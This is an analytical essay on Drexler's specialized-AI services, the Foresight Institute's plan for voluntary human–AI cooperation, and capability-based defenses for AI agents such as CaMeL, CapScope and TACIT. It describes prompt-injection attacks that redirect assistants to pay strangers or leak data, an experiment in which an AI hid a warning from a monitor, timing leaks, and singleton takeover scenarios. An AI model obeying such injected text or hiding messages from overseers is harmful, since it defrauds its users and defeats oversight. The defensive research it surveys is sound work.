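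Drexler recognized that specialization takes more than computing power. The people who know enough about cardiology or materials to choose the training data and judge the results mostly work in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, not AI companies. Someone also has to choose the right model for each request and keep track of the context as work moves between models. AI companies had found it easier to spend more on one general model. Drexler expected these obstacles to shrink as AI systems learned to help experts build models and to coordinate the results.

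These are transaction costs in Coase's sense, and Drexler convincingly explains why they had held specialization back. The prediction is less certain, because the same help with data and testing would also make it easier to add cardiology to a general model.

Drexler's example of the new pattern was Biomni, a biomedical research system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialized tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Biomni shows a general system benefiting greatly from specialized parts. It is weaker evidence that many specialized AI models will do better than one general model with good tools, because some of those parts are databases and ordinary programs.

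In the same essay, Drexler described generality as a specialty of its own. Large models would interpret requests, keep track of context and direct smaller models specialized in particular subjects. These large models closely resemble the overseer that worried Ngo. Drexler acknowledged that a model with few abilities of its own could direct enormous resources, and suggested filtering its training data and giving it access only to selected specialists. These measures would restrict what the coordinating model can do, but having less knowledge may also make it worse at combining specialists in new ways.

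By January 2026 Drexler had pulled the series together in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which describes the state of the art as "a pool of resources, not a creature". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, presented this as a shift from thinking about singular systems to an ecology. Drexler wrote that systems with multiple components had become dominant. That is true of how people use models, but a system's components can all run on the same model.

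### General models in teams by December 2026

Forecasts from around the end of 2025 disagreed. Edwards (2025), in *Insiders say the future of AI will be smaller and cheaper*, reported that people in the industry expected a move from massive models to small specialized agents, some of which could run on a laptop. The economist Arnold Kling, in *Some Guesses about AI in 2026*, thought start-ups that built AI for a single profession were deluded, because a leading general model was probably already the best product for that profession and, if not, would be within months. Kling's argument implies that a specialized model has to earn back its training cost before the next general model overtakes it, a constraint the table above leaves out.

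Schiestle and Imbrie, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described a middle course. They expected foundation models from a few big companies to lead to "compound AI systems", which combine at least one AI model with other components, much as electricity eventually led to more distributed power systems.

By December 2026 a few general models were doing most of the tasks that people gave to AI, and developers often ran them as teams of agents with different roles. Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* describes an early example, NovelSeek, a system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that develops training methods and network designs for particular scientific tasks. One example can't show whether a single agent with the same computing budget would do as well.

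In this pattern, developers put many abilities into one model because that gets better results than building a specialist for each, so Shah and Ngo were mostly right about training. Drexler was mostly right about use, since people give copies of a model separate, bounded jobs, pass work between them and check the results. NovelSeek also fits the CAIS account of AI research, in which systems with bounded tasks develop better systems for other tasks.

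The merged model undermines some of the safety measures that Drexler proposed in 2019. One was a monitor for suspicious requests, such as a food service's request for nerve poisons. The monitor works if the food service has no knowledge of chemistry and has to request it. A copy of a general model may already have that knowledge, so it could plan a poisoning without making a suspicious request, though obtaining the ingredients might still require one. Developers can restrict which tools and files the copy uses, but they can't assume that its knowledge is limited to its job.

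### Whether copies of one model can form a market

Hayek's argument for prices assumes that people know different things, and it matters most when they also want different things. A team of copies of the same AI may meet neither condition.

In the discussion of Barnett's post, one critic argued that the copies of GPT-4 were closer to a single agent than to a society, because they had no factions and shared the same memories and the same values, apart from what their instructions added. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service, and that nobody had seen its copies coordinate to pursue a long-term goal. Both descriptions were accurate, since sharing a model makes it easier for copies to act together but doesn't by itself provide a plan for them to follow.

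Copies can still know different things. If one has read a hospital's records and another a factory's maintenance log, each has the sort of local knowledge Hayek had in mind, even though their training was identical. But knowledge is much easier to collect from copies than from people. A copy can pass on its complete notes almost instantly, and the recipient will interpret them much as the sender did. A coordinator could therefore manage quite a large team without prices, as long as it could read all their notes.

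The interests of copies of the same model depend mainly on who they work for. If two copies belong to the same company, and one proves theorems while the other simulates fluids, they would get different benefits from a faster machine, so bids could help divide the computing between them. But the company could also ask each copy how much it would benefit, unless training had taught them to exaggerate their needs. Copies that work for different companies have different interests, as two lawyers from the same law school do when they represent different clients. The 1988 argument about prices then applies, whether or not the AIs run on the same model.

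Copies of a model have a harder time checking one another's work. According to a recent argument about "societies of thought", summarized by Bownds (2026), strong reasoning often comes from structured disagreement, even when a single model simulates all the participants. Similarly, one of Barnett's readers had noticed that after a user tricked GPT-4 into breaking its rules, a fresh session that saw only the output could spot the violation. A fresh copy can catch this kind of mistake because the mistake came from the conversation, but it is much less likely to catch one that came from training. Three reviewers who each miss one flaw in ten will all miss the same flaw only one time in a thousand if their misses are unrelated, but one time in ten if the misses come from the same gap in their training.

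Drexler answered in 2023 that developers can make models differ through further training and instructions. This should help, but it is hard to know how much underlying variety this adds, and models from different companies would be safer for important checks.

Shared training could also cause trouble even in a market where the owners are separate. A price is informative partly because it combines many people's judgments, and their errors tend to cancel out. If most traders run on the same model, a false news story that fools one of them may fool the others too. The price would then move as if thousands of independent traders had reached the same conclusion.

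## The Foresight Institute's plan for voluntary cooperation between humans and AIs

In comprehensive AI services (CAIS), the services are tools, and Drexler left open who would own them. The Foresight Institute's plan is broader: it covers property, contracts and defense, and it includes AIs as possible parties to an agreement, alongside people and companies. Its link to agoric computing is much better documented, because Miller helped write the plan and it quotes the 1988 papers.

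### From the agoric papers to *Gaming the Future*

Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, and the acknowledgements of the 1988 papers mention its support. Miller is a senior fellow there, according to the institute's biographies. He and Peterson wrote the plan with Allison Duettmann, the institute's president, who studied philosophy and public policy with a focus on AI safety.

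The three discussed draft chapters in a monthly seminar. The Foresight Institute's *Intelligent Cooperation Intro* summarizes the first meeting, where they described AI as many systems for particular tasks, within a society that evolves along with them. The finished book, the institute's *Gaming the Future*, came out in 2022.

A revised version began to appear on LessWrong in October 2024. Duettmann (2024), in *Gaming the Future*, called it much simplified and offered it as background to the institute's AI grants and to the d/acc movement. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, expanded the name in *d/acc* (2025) as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Supporters want to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves or that spread power more widely.

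The revision is also more cautious. The Foresight Institute's *2. Overview*, from the original book, says that blockchains (shared records that many computers maintain and check) make institutions incorruptible and that smart contracts democratize the right of contract. In 2024 Duettmann wrote only that smart contracts "might" democratize that right, and left out the claim about incorruptible institutions.

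The acknowledgements credit the key ideas of "Paretotopia" to Miller, in collaboration with Drexler. In a Paretotopian future, nearly everyone gains by their own standards. Drexler argued in talks that such futures could become a realistic goal because advanced technology could increase resources so much that rivals would do better to share them than to fight.

In an invented example, two rivals each hold 1 unit of resources, and each gains 1 point for every tenfold increase in its own holdings. They can split future resources equally or fight over them. The winner of a fight gets all the new resources, and the loser keeps only its original 1 unit.

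| Growth in total resources | Points from sharing | Points from winning | Chance of winning that makes a fight worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.041 | 0.079 | Above 52% |
| A thousandfold | 3.0 | 3.3 | Above 91% |

Growth makes the case for sharing much stronger, but only because each extra unit matters less than the one before. An AI or a government that valued every unit equally would fight if its chance of winning were above about 50%. One that mainly wanted to be stronger than its rival would gain little from shared growth.

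### Civilization as an existing superintelligence

The book's argument begins in *2. Skim the Manual*, where Duettmann (2025) quotes the 1988 thought experiment about a sealed box that solves problems for rewards and concludes that civilization is already a superintelligence. Its members know different things, and institutions let them use one another's knowledge. Someone can mail a birthday present without knowing anything about trucks or flight schedules, and the postal clerk doesn't have to know about the birthday. Duettmann compares the post office counter to the interface between two programs.

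The Foresight Institute's *9. Welcome New Players* adds that this superintelligence is aligned with human interests, because it increasingly favors voluntary cooperation. The usual alternative in AI safety is to build one extremely powerful system with the right values. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson call a system that dominates the world an "AGI singleton", and they would rather extend civilization's existing arrangements to include AIs.

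The Foresight Institute's *4. Skim the Manual* describes civilization as having a "paretotropism", meaning that it moves toward states that are generally better for everyone without having goals of its own, much as plants grow toward light without planning to. This idea develops the 1988 claim that a market can be intelligent without having goals as a whole.

The book supports its case for voluntary cooperation with historical evidence. Around 1820, nine in ten people lived on less than $1.90 a day, compared with about one in ten in 2015. Violent deaths have fallen relative to population, although the book's notes mention estimates of violence's share of deaths in prehistoric and nonstate societies that range from under 5% to about 60%. The notes also cite a warning that the long peace since 1945 may just be a gap between major wars. The decline in poverty is good evidence that most people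 have gained, but weaker evidence that voluntary exchange was the cause, because governments also built sewers, ran schools and paid for vaccination, often with compulsory taxes.

### Voluntary interaction as the test of improvement

People disagree about what a good future would be, and AIs may disagree with them even more. The book therefore defines improvement by Pareto preference, which does not require shared values. Situation B is Pareto-preferred to situation A if at least one party prefers B and nobody prefers A.

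The Foresight Institute chapter gives two reasons against the simpler test of adding up everyone's gains and losses. First, there may be no meaningful way to compare a gain to a human with a loss to a very different mind. Second, adding up gains can start fights. If Alice tells Bob "I'll be more better off than you'll be worse off" and goes ahead, Bob will resist. In what the book calls a Hobbesian trap, Bob may see this coming and strike first, and Alice, expecting that, may strike even earlier.

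A rule against involuntary dealings could prevent the trap by serving as a Schelling point, a solution people settle on because each expects the others to. Rivals often accept a river as a border for this reason, even if neither thinks it is the fairest line. Parties may keep to the rule even when they would gain by breaking it, because a violation would weaken the norm and free everyone else to cheat too.

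In the book, "voluntary" means freely consented to when applied to humans, while other parties' responses only have to follow from their "internal logic". The second standard comes from object-oriented programming, where an object answers a request according to its own code. The comparison leaves out the important fact that people, companies and robots can use force. Encapsulation protects an object's right to refuse, but among these parties that right exists only if somebody defends it.

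### Cryptocommerce

The book proposes to make agreements cheaper and more reliable through cryptocommerce, commerce based on cryptography in which code enforces contracts and records property. The Foresight Institute's *5. Improve Cooperation* explains the principle with a vending machine, which holds both the drink and the payment before it releases either. A customer who walks away halfway through leaves the coins in the machine. The JavaScript escrow contract from 2013 likewise held both the money and the shares before releasing either.

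Such code cannot judge the quality of what it delivers, so the chapter proposes a split contract, which leaves that judgment to human arbitrators. Its example is the American Information Exchange, a computer marketplace for information designed in the 1980s. A customer named Barbara wanted to know whether a co-working space in Palo Alto made sense. If a consultant delivered a report and she did not respond within 30 days, the consultant got the full payment. She could stop the payment only by stating that the report did not meet her terms, and the arbitrators then decided. With a paper contract, she could keep the money and leave the consultant to sue.

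The chapter also discusses public goods, some of which Miller and Drexler had considered too difficult for markets to handle in 1988. Suppose an improvement to free software costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten users. All ten gain if each pays $80, but each may hope the others will pay. In an assurance contract, users pledge $80 each and pay only if the pledges reach $800. In the economist Alex Tabarrok's version, everyone who pledged receives a prize if the total falls short.

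With a prize of $5, a user who pledges gains $20 if the other nine also pledge, and $5 if they don't. A user who does not pledge gets nothing in either case, so pledging is always better. This is true only because the project needs all ten pledges. With an eleventh user, someone could get the full $100 benefit for free, so users could again wait for one another to pledge.

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson admit that cryptocommerce may still be as far from maturity as the ARPANET was from today's web. People who run the computers that add transactions to a blockchain can sometimes profit by delaying or reordering them, and criminals can use public records of payments to choose whom to rob. Code is also much better at controlling entries in its own records than things outside them. For example, it can transfer the title to a house without being able to make the previous owner leave.

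### Mutual checks instead of one ruling power

Voluntary cooperation still requires somebody to stop parties from using force. The book favors many powers that restrain one another over a single enforcer, because one dominant power can break the rules without fearing a response. The Foresight Institute chapter ranks systems by how well they avoid central control. It puts language first because nobody decides what words mean for everyone. Markets are second because companies plan centrally within themselves but have to deal with one another, and governments are last.

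The plan's main historical model is the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which ended the Thirty Years' War and named guarantor powers that injured parties could call on. (The chapter names Spain and France, but the guarantors were France and Sweden.) If one member of such an arrangement grew threatening, the others would combine against it. The precedent is less encouraging than the chapter suggests, since France was itself at war with the Holy Roman Empire by the mid-1670s.

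The Foresight Institute chapter on AI also draws on the US Constitution, which gives officials limited powers and sets institutions against one another to avoid tyranny. The book argues that AI policy should likewise focus on avoiding the worst outcomes. It quotes Drexler's early suggestion that AI systems could control other AI systems. The book dates this suggestion to 1988, but its footnote cites *Engines of Creation*, published in 1986.

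The chapter also applies the Hobbesian trap to AI. If a government believes a rival will soon have an AI capable of taking over the world, it has a reason to attack first. The belief is dangerous even if such an AI is impossible. This is a good argument against openly racing to build a singleton, and it applies even if the builders mean well.

Mutual checks work only if no party is too large. The chapter acknowledges that the expectation of voluntary dealings can collapse once one party is nearly as big as the rest of the world combined. The book expresses the hope that an ecosystem of specialists will remain more useful than one universal system. Drexler relied on the same hope in 2019.

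### From tools to participants

In 1988 Miller and Drexler saw no moral case for giving simple programs freedom. They thought objects could make their own decisions about resources as long as the results served the people using the system.

Evolution gave humans goals such as caring for children because these helped genes spread, but people now value their children for their own sake. In their 2022 book, Duettmann, Miller and Peterson suggest that more advanced AIs could develop similarly as they specialize: "There is no reason for those instrumental goals not to evolve into felt goals." An AI with felt goals might have interests that matter morally, and the market would then have to serve AIs as well as human users.

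The change also has a practical motive, since according to the book it is extremely hard to work out which values an AI should have or to predict which values it will develop. If AIs can get what they want only through voluntary cooperation, the Foresight Institute chapter argues, "we need not worry about their goal structure". An AI that wants more resources would have to earn them. Safety would then depend mostly on the barriers around the AI rather than on its values, so a single serious failure of those barriers could be disastrous.

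The chapter combines barriers with other methods. Someone who gives an AI a task can choose the AI carefully, inspect how it works, limit what it can do, explain the request, reward cooperation and monitor the results. Each method covers some weaknesses of the others. Monitoring may be the hardest. In an experiment by de Witt and colleagues, an AI had inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal. When asked for investment advice, it gave a cryptic answer about clouds on the horizon, and another AI worked out the hidden warning.

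AIs could also lower the transaction costs that have kept trade out of most software. An AI assistant might find a trading partner overnight and compare thousands of possible terms. If two assistants can read each other's code, each can check that the other will keep a promise before agreeing. The chapter warns that AIs might use this ability to cooperate with one another better than humans can.

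The chapter combines Drexler's two proposals to describe how AIs would work together. It quotes him on services that develop new services, then adds the prices and trade that CAIS left out. But it says only that market methods "might still work" for coordinating such systems, and it offers no new evidence that they would.

If AIs can have interests, the 1988 vision of programs that copy themselves and go broke needs to be reconsidered. The last chapter of the revised book, *7. Iterate the Game*, accepts that competition may push most future minds to subsistence, where they earn just enough to keep running, but argues that they need not suffer. It claims that if their work requires no thought, nobody is there to suffer, and that if it does, unhappy thinkers have no advantage over happy ones. The second claim extrapolates from human office work to minds that could be very different. Even if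 suffering brings no advantage, competition would not necessarily remove it.

### A computer in the garage

A hypothetical example shows how the plan would judge a deal. An AI that keeps its own earnings rents a computer for 70 units a month. The firm that supplies and maintains the machine gets 40 units, and the homeowner who keeps it in a garage gets 30.

| Party | Benefit per month | Cost per month | Net gain |
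|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Computing worth 100 | Payment of 70 | 30 |
| Firm | Income of 40 | Equipment and repairs, 25 | 15 |
| Homeowner | Income of 30 | Heat and lost space, 10 | 20 |

All three accept, and each is better off by its own standards. Nobody has to decide whether 30 units matter as much to an AI as 20 do to a person. Code can hold the rent in escrow and release it only while the computer is running.

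If the cooling fans also keep a neighbor awake, and the neighbor would pay up to 45 units a month for quiet, the four parties together still gain 65 − 45 = 20. The deal would pass a test that adds up gains and losses, but it fails the Pareto test because the neighbor preferred things as they were. The contract hasn't changed, and the code will enforce it just as reliably.

The computer runs whether or not the neighbor has a right to quiet, but that right determines who bears the cost of the noise. If the neighbor has that right, the others must buy consent. They could pay 50, which would leave the neighbor 5 ahead and the others 15 to share. If the homeowner instead has a right to make noise, the neighbor could offer at most 45 to stop the computer, which is less than the 65 the others would lose.

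With two such neighbors, the rule also determines whether the computer runs. Together they lose 90, so if they have a right to quiet, the others cannot afford to buy their consent. If they have no such right, they could pay 35 each to stop the noise, but each may wait for the other to pay. An assurance contract might help, but it might also encourage the homeowner to threaten to install noisy machines just to be paid not to.

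Consent therefore settles little until someone decides whose consent is necessary. In Foresight Institute Radio's *NFTs and Engineering Property Rights*, the software engineer Kate Sills suggested that property law, unlike contract law, has to deal with people who never signed anything. *7. Iterate the Game* acknowledges this limit: "Even what we mean by 'voluntarism' is not written in stone". It treats every right beyond control of one's own body as a convention that people negotiate, much as many countries set the age of consent to contracts at 18. That is a reasonable account of how rights develop, but people who never signed anything may have little influence over the negotiation.

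If the AI's developer trained it to accept any price, its consent would follow from its internal logic but would not be evidence that the deal was good for it. The homeowner's consent is also uncertain, because the AI may know much more about the risks. One reader of the book objected that people make systematic mistakes, so trades with superintelligent AIs could easily leave them worse off. Identifying which trades are good for people would require solving a large part of the value problem that the plan tries to avoid.

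### Bargaining power, weapons and enforcement

The book's discussion of Gmail shows how a voluntary arrangement can be unfair. People choose to use Gmail, but Google can close an account under vague rules and cut off everything its owner manages through it. The Foresight Institute chapter calls this "a very poor form of cooperation". It proposes making it easier to leave, for instance by letting people carry a reputation from one platform to another without revealing who they are. This should help as long as several platforms want the customer.

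The same reader compared humans facing superintelligent AIs to orangutans, which gained nothing from the growth of voluntary trade among humans. The Foresight Institute chapter attributes the mistreatment of animals to the lack of voluntary arrangements between species, and notes that humans still have time to create some with AIs. It also argues from comparative advantage that an AI that is better at everything may still gain by concentrating on some tasks and buying the rest from people. But people could have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to live on. The chapter's better suggestion is to strengthen humans' position with AI assistants and, eventually, changes to human bodies and brains.

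Weapons are a harder problem because mutual checks mainly deter parties that have something to lose. A small group that wants to destroy civilization may not care about retaliation. If 10,000 groups could each build a catastrophic weapon, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it in a given year, there would be a nearly 10% chance that at least one group would use its weapon that year.

The Foresight Institute's *7. Defend Against Physical Threats* proposes "multipolar active shields", defense systems whose operators also watch one another. Tamper-resistant records and widespread cameras would let people check on those doing the monitoring. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a weakness in defenses like these. The defenders' AI must obey the law, while an attacker's AI can ignore it and may need to win in only one area, such as biological weapons. More watchers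 would improve the odds of catching an attack but would also intrude on many people who had not agreed to be watched.

*7. Iterate the Game* concedes that physical enforcement departs from the book's preference for order that emerges without a plan, but argues that inaction also shapes what later generations can do, and that a catastrophe would leave them no choices. This justifies some enforcement but doesn't settle who controls it. Governments control the territory where programmers live and computers run, so they will probably enforce many of the rules for a long time. The Foresight Institute's *A Peaceful Transition into Cryptocommerce* therefore discusses how existing law and code might develop together, with the new system growing inside the old one.

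### The rival case for central authority

*Towards mutually assured cooperation* accepts many of the same dangers, including the risk that countries will attack to stop a rival's AI, but draws the opposite conclusion. It recommends one shared AI program under international oversight, so that no country has to fear what another is building in secret.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) concerns the settlement of space, where some people hope for an enormous variety of independent societies. It warns that without a power to uphold the law, such freedom could become a war of all against all, and it considers surveillance by superintelligent AI as a remedy. The title refers to a "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends against attack, all of which voluntary cooperation needs.

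Duettmann, Miller and Peterson reply that a central power strong enough to prevent every war is strong enough to become a tyranny. A shared AI program could also turn into the singleton they fear if one faction took it over. These are serious risks, and advocates of central authority need a way to limit that authority. But defenders of mutual checks have to explain how so many independent powers would agree quickly enough to stop a dangerous project.

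The two plans may be closer in practice than they sound. Countries that inspect one another's AI projects need common rules about what inspectors can see and what happens to a country that refuses inspection, and an international overseer would need much the same rules. The main difference is whether the overseer would have its own forces or would have to persuade its members to act.

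## Whether capability security can hold AI agents to agreed limits

The Foresight Institute's plan allows for AIs with almost any goals, provided they cannot get past the barriers protecting other people's property. Duettmann holds that every good future depends on secure computers, from the hardware to the user's screen. The plan favors capability security, which controls access through unforgeable references. Researchers have recently tried this and related methods on AI agents, with good results against some kinds of attack.

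### An assistant that reads mail and pays bills

Suppose Ana has an AI assistant that can read her email and send money from her bank account. She asks it to pay a plumber's invoice. While looking for the invoice, it reads a stranger's email containing an instruction to send £900 to another account. This is a prompt injection, an attempt to control an AI by hiding instructions in text it will read. The stranger has no access to Ana's money, but the assistant does, and a language model receives both Ana's request and the stranger's email as text.

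Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone can trick it into misusing access it legitimately has. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

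The compiler could have checked the names users gave it, but its programmers had no way to know which files would later become sensitive. Tymshare tried adding rules, and the conditions for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. With capabilities, the user gives the compiler a reference to the output file instead of its name. A user without access to the billing file has no reference to that file to give.

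A related principle, least authority, is to give a program only the access its task needs. The part of Ana's assistant that reads email needs no access to the bank. The part that pays needs only a capability to pay the plumber, up to perhaps £200. If the stranger's email fools the assistant, Ana can lose at most £200, and only to her plumber. *CapSeal* (2026) applies the same idea to passwords and keys by letting an agent use them without receiving them.

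Capabilities do not stop every attack of this kind. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved this for a small formal programming language in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. Capabilities prevent the attack when the attacker has to point to the thing to be misused. But an attacker can also influence a deputy's choice among its own capabilities. If Ana's assistant can pay both her plumber and her landlord, a forged reminder might lead it to pay the landlord twice. Rajani and colleagues proved that a system can prevent these attacks too if it tracks where every piece of data came from and what that data influenced.

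### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

The best-known design of this type for AI agents is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It handles a request in four steps:

1. A language model that sees only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
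2. When the program needs something from an email or web page, another language model reads the text and returns a value, such as an amount. This model has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy and allows or blocks the action.

The stranger's email never reaches the model that writes the program, so it cannot add a payment to that program. It can still corrupt a value the program uses, so the labels are necessary. CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities, but they are records of where data came from, not unforgeable references. CaMeL therefore draws as much on data tracking as on the mechanism of the 1988 papers.

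Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example of a rule for payments: block the payment if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. Applied to Ana, it works like this:

| Ana's request | Source of recipient | Source of amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Dana £120 | Ana | Ana | Allowed |
| Pay Dana whatever her invoice says | Ana | Email | Blocked |
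| Pay the invoice that came today | Email | Email | Blocked |

The rule stops theft, but it also stops the assistant from doing much of what Ana wanted it for. She could accept amounts of up to £200 from emails, but she would then risk paying a false bill of that size.

The same trade-off appears in tests. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and no attacks on the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark covering banking, travel, office work and workplace chat. CaMeL completed 49 tasks. Another 22 failed, both with CaMeL alone and with the extension described below, because the plan did not do what the user wanted. Both versions blocked 17 tasks for breaking a security rule. Better models should write better plans, but they will not help when a rule forbids what the user asked for.

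CaMeL checks each action separately, but many agreements concern a sequence of actions. CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking the whole plan before anything runs. It can require a person's approval before the agent disconnects a computer, or require that the agent eventually resolve every incident it opens. Ordinary access control can't enforce the second kind of rule, because an agent that takes a payment and never delivers has used only what it had permission to use. However, CaMeLoT checks only that the plan includes the promised step, which could still fail when the agent tries it.

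### When one agent instructs another

A decentralized system of AIs needs protection that still works when agents deal with one another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's protection does not automatically extend to these interactions. They built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague named Julie a summary of some job applications. The applicant database contained a hidden malicious instruction. The coordinator and the agent that read the database both treated this instruction as data. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as instructions from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

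Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request two channels. One carries instructions and must not contain anything derived from a tool's output. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's planning model never sees. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 attempts per model and setting:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
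| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

These are excellent results, although the newer models resisted nearly all of the attacks without any help. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, so this doesn't show how well the models would resist attackers who adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which such attackers had some success against every leading model tested.

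On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL's protection lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. Most failures occurred because an agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than lighter defenses.

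Agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen are harder to protect. A rule can refer to a payment tool because the tool's function is clear, but the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that follow a plan a model writes in advance, with branches for everything that might appear on the screen. These agents kept up to 57% of the performance of unprotected leading models. Attackers could not add steps to the plan, but they could steer an agent into an existing branch, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice that the agent expected to close.

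Multi-CaMeL also assumes a hierarchy in which each agent has one superior and treats it as a trusted user. The Foresight Institute's plan is mostly about agents that are equals and have different owners. If Ana's assistant negotiates with the plumber's, neither should take instructions from the other, so each can treat the other's messages as data. But a negotiator has to let the other side's offers affect what it does next, and these designs try to restrict that influence. Peters-Gill and colleagues left communication between equals for future work.

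### Giving each agent its own access

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) tests least authority more directly with CapScope, a system for teams of coding agents. Before any agent read the files, a model used the developer's request and a list of file names to estimate what access the job would need. Ordinary code then set that estimate as the upper limit and gave each agent part of the access. For example, the agent that repairs the program can edit it, but the agent that runs tests cannot.

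They planted malicious instructions in five small programs with bugs and compared four arrangements, with 75 runs of each:

| Access | Attack succeeded | Bug repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per job, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| Separate access for each agent (CapScope) | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

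The list of forbidden actions was nearly useless because the attacks asked for things that would be normal in some other job. In 34 of CapScope's 75 runs, an agent still tried to do what the attacker wanted, but it usually lacked the access. The three successful attacks all came through a file of instructions that the coordinator reads. Bouras and colleagues attribute these to grants that were wider than necessary and to injected text that influenced which access an agent received. A capability system enforces such grants like any others, so whoever hands out access can become the confused deputy. The experiment used only one model and simple bugs, but the difference between 33 and 3 successful attacks is large.

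TACIT, described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is the design closest to the 1988 papers. Agents using TACIT act by writing code in a restricted form of the programming language Scala, in which capabilities are ordinary objects. The compiler works out which capabilities each piece of code could use and rejects code that exceeds its limits before it runs. Secret data comes in a wrapper, and code can process it only with functions that hold no capabilities and so cannot send it anywhere.

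With the wrapper, no secret reached the agent's output in 131 trials with each of two models. Without it, no secrets leaked in 98.5% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 91.6% with MiniMax M2.5. MiniMax leaked them in 8 of the 11 trials where the user simply asked for them or pretended to be entitled to them. Writing in Scala did little harm to performance. Scores on customer service tasks rose by 0.8 to 3.7 points compared with ordinary tool use, and the share of software problems solved fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

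TACIT does not cover leaks through timing. An agent could reveal one bit of a secret by working slowly if the bit is 1 and quickly if it is 0. Repeating this 128 times would reveal a 128-bit encryption key.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

All these designs depend on the software beneath them, as Miller and Drexler warned in 1988. The strongest evidence that people can make that software secure is seL4, which controls access through capabilities. It is a kernel, the part of an operating system that shares out memory and processor time and keeps programs apart.

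According to the seL4 project, mathematical proofs show that the kernel's machine code on ARM and RISC-V processors does exactly what its specification describes, and that programs cannot read or change data without permission. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases somebody tries, the proofs cover every case within their assumptions. They rule out entire classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

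seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the guarantee to hold:

- The hardware works as the mathematical model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly.
- For secrecy, information leaks only through channels in the model, which leaves out timing.

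On a computer running seL4, the program that reads Ana's email could not tamper with the program that pays her bills. But the seL4 project says that a proof establishes exactly what was stated, which may not be what was meant. seL4's proofs would not show that the payment program is correct, or that Ana gave it sensible limits.

Few computers have this level of protection, and attackers are improving quickly. In the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two new OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which includes tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for an earlier model, but none in the top category.

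This is strong evidence that AIs will get through the defenses of ordinary networks. It is weaker evidence that they will get through systems made of small, isolated and verified parts, because smarter attackers do not make a proof less valid. They have to attack the proof's assumptions or the unverified programs running above the kernel.

The results do weaken one of Duettmann's arguments. Duettmann suggests that cryptocurrency is a good proving ground because thieves quickly destroy insecure software. But the software that survives has withstood only the attackers it has faced so far, and an AI could still break a contract that human attackers had failed to break for ten years.

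### Flaws, excessive access and permitted harm

An AI agent could do harm because of a flaw in the software, because somebody gave it too much access, or by using its access in permitted ways. Capability security helps with these to very different degrees:

| Cause | Example with Ana's assistant | Effect of capability security |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the implementation | A bug lets the mail reader take over the payment program | Contains the damage, unless the flaw is in the layer that enforces the limits |
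| Too much access | Ana lets the assistant pay anyone any amount | Makes narrow limits possible, but someone has to choose them |
| Permitted actions | The assistant talks Ana into a bad investment | Can cap the amount, but cannot judge the advice |

Capability security was designed to prevent excessive access, and CapScope's results show that it works. Choosing the limits is still difficult. Two of CapScope's repairs failed because the initial estimate left out access the job required. A system can ask its user to approve exceptions, but Odersky and colleagues point out that people tire of such requests and tend to ignore them.

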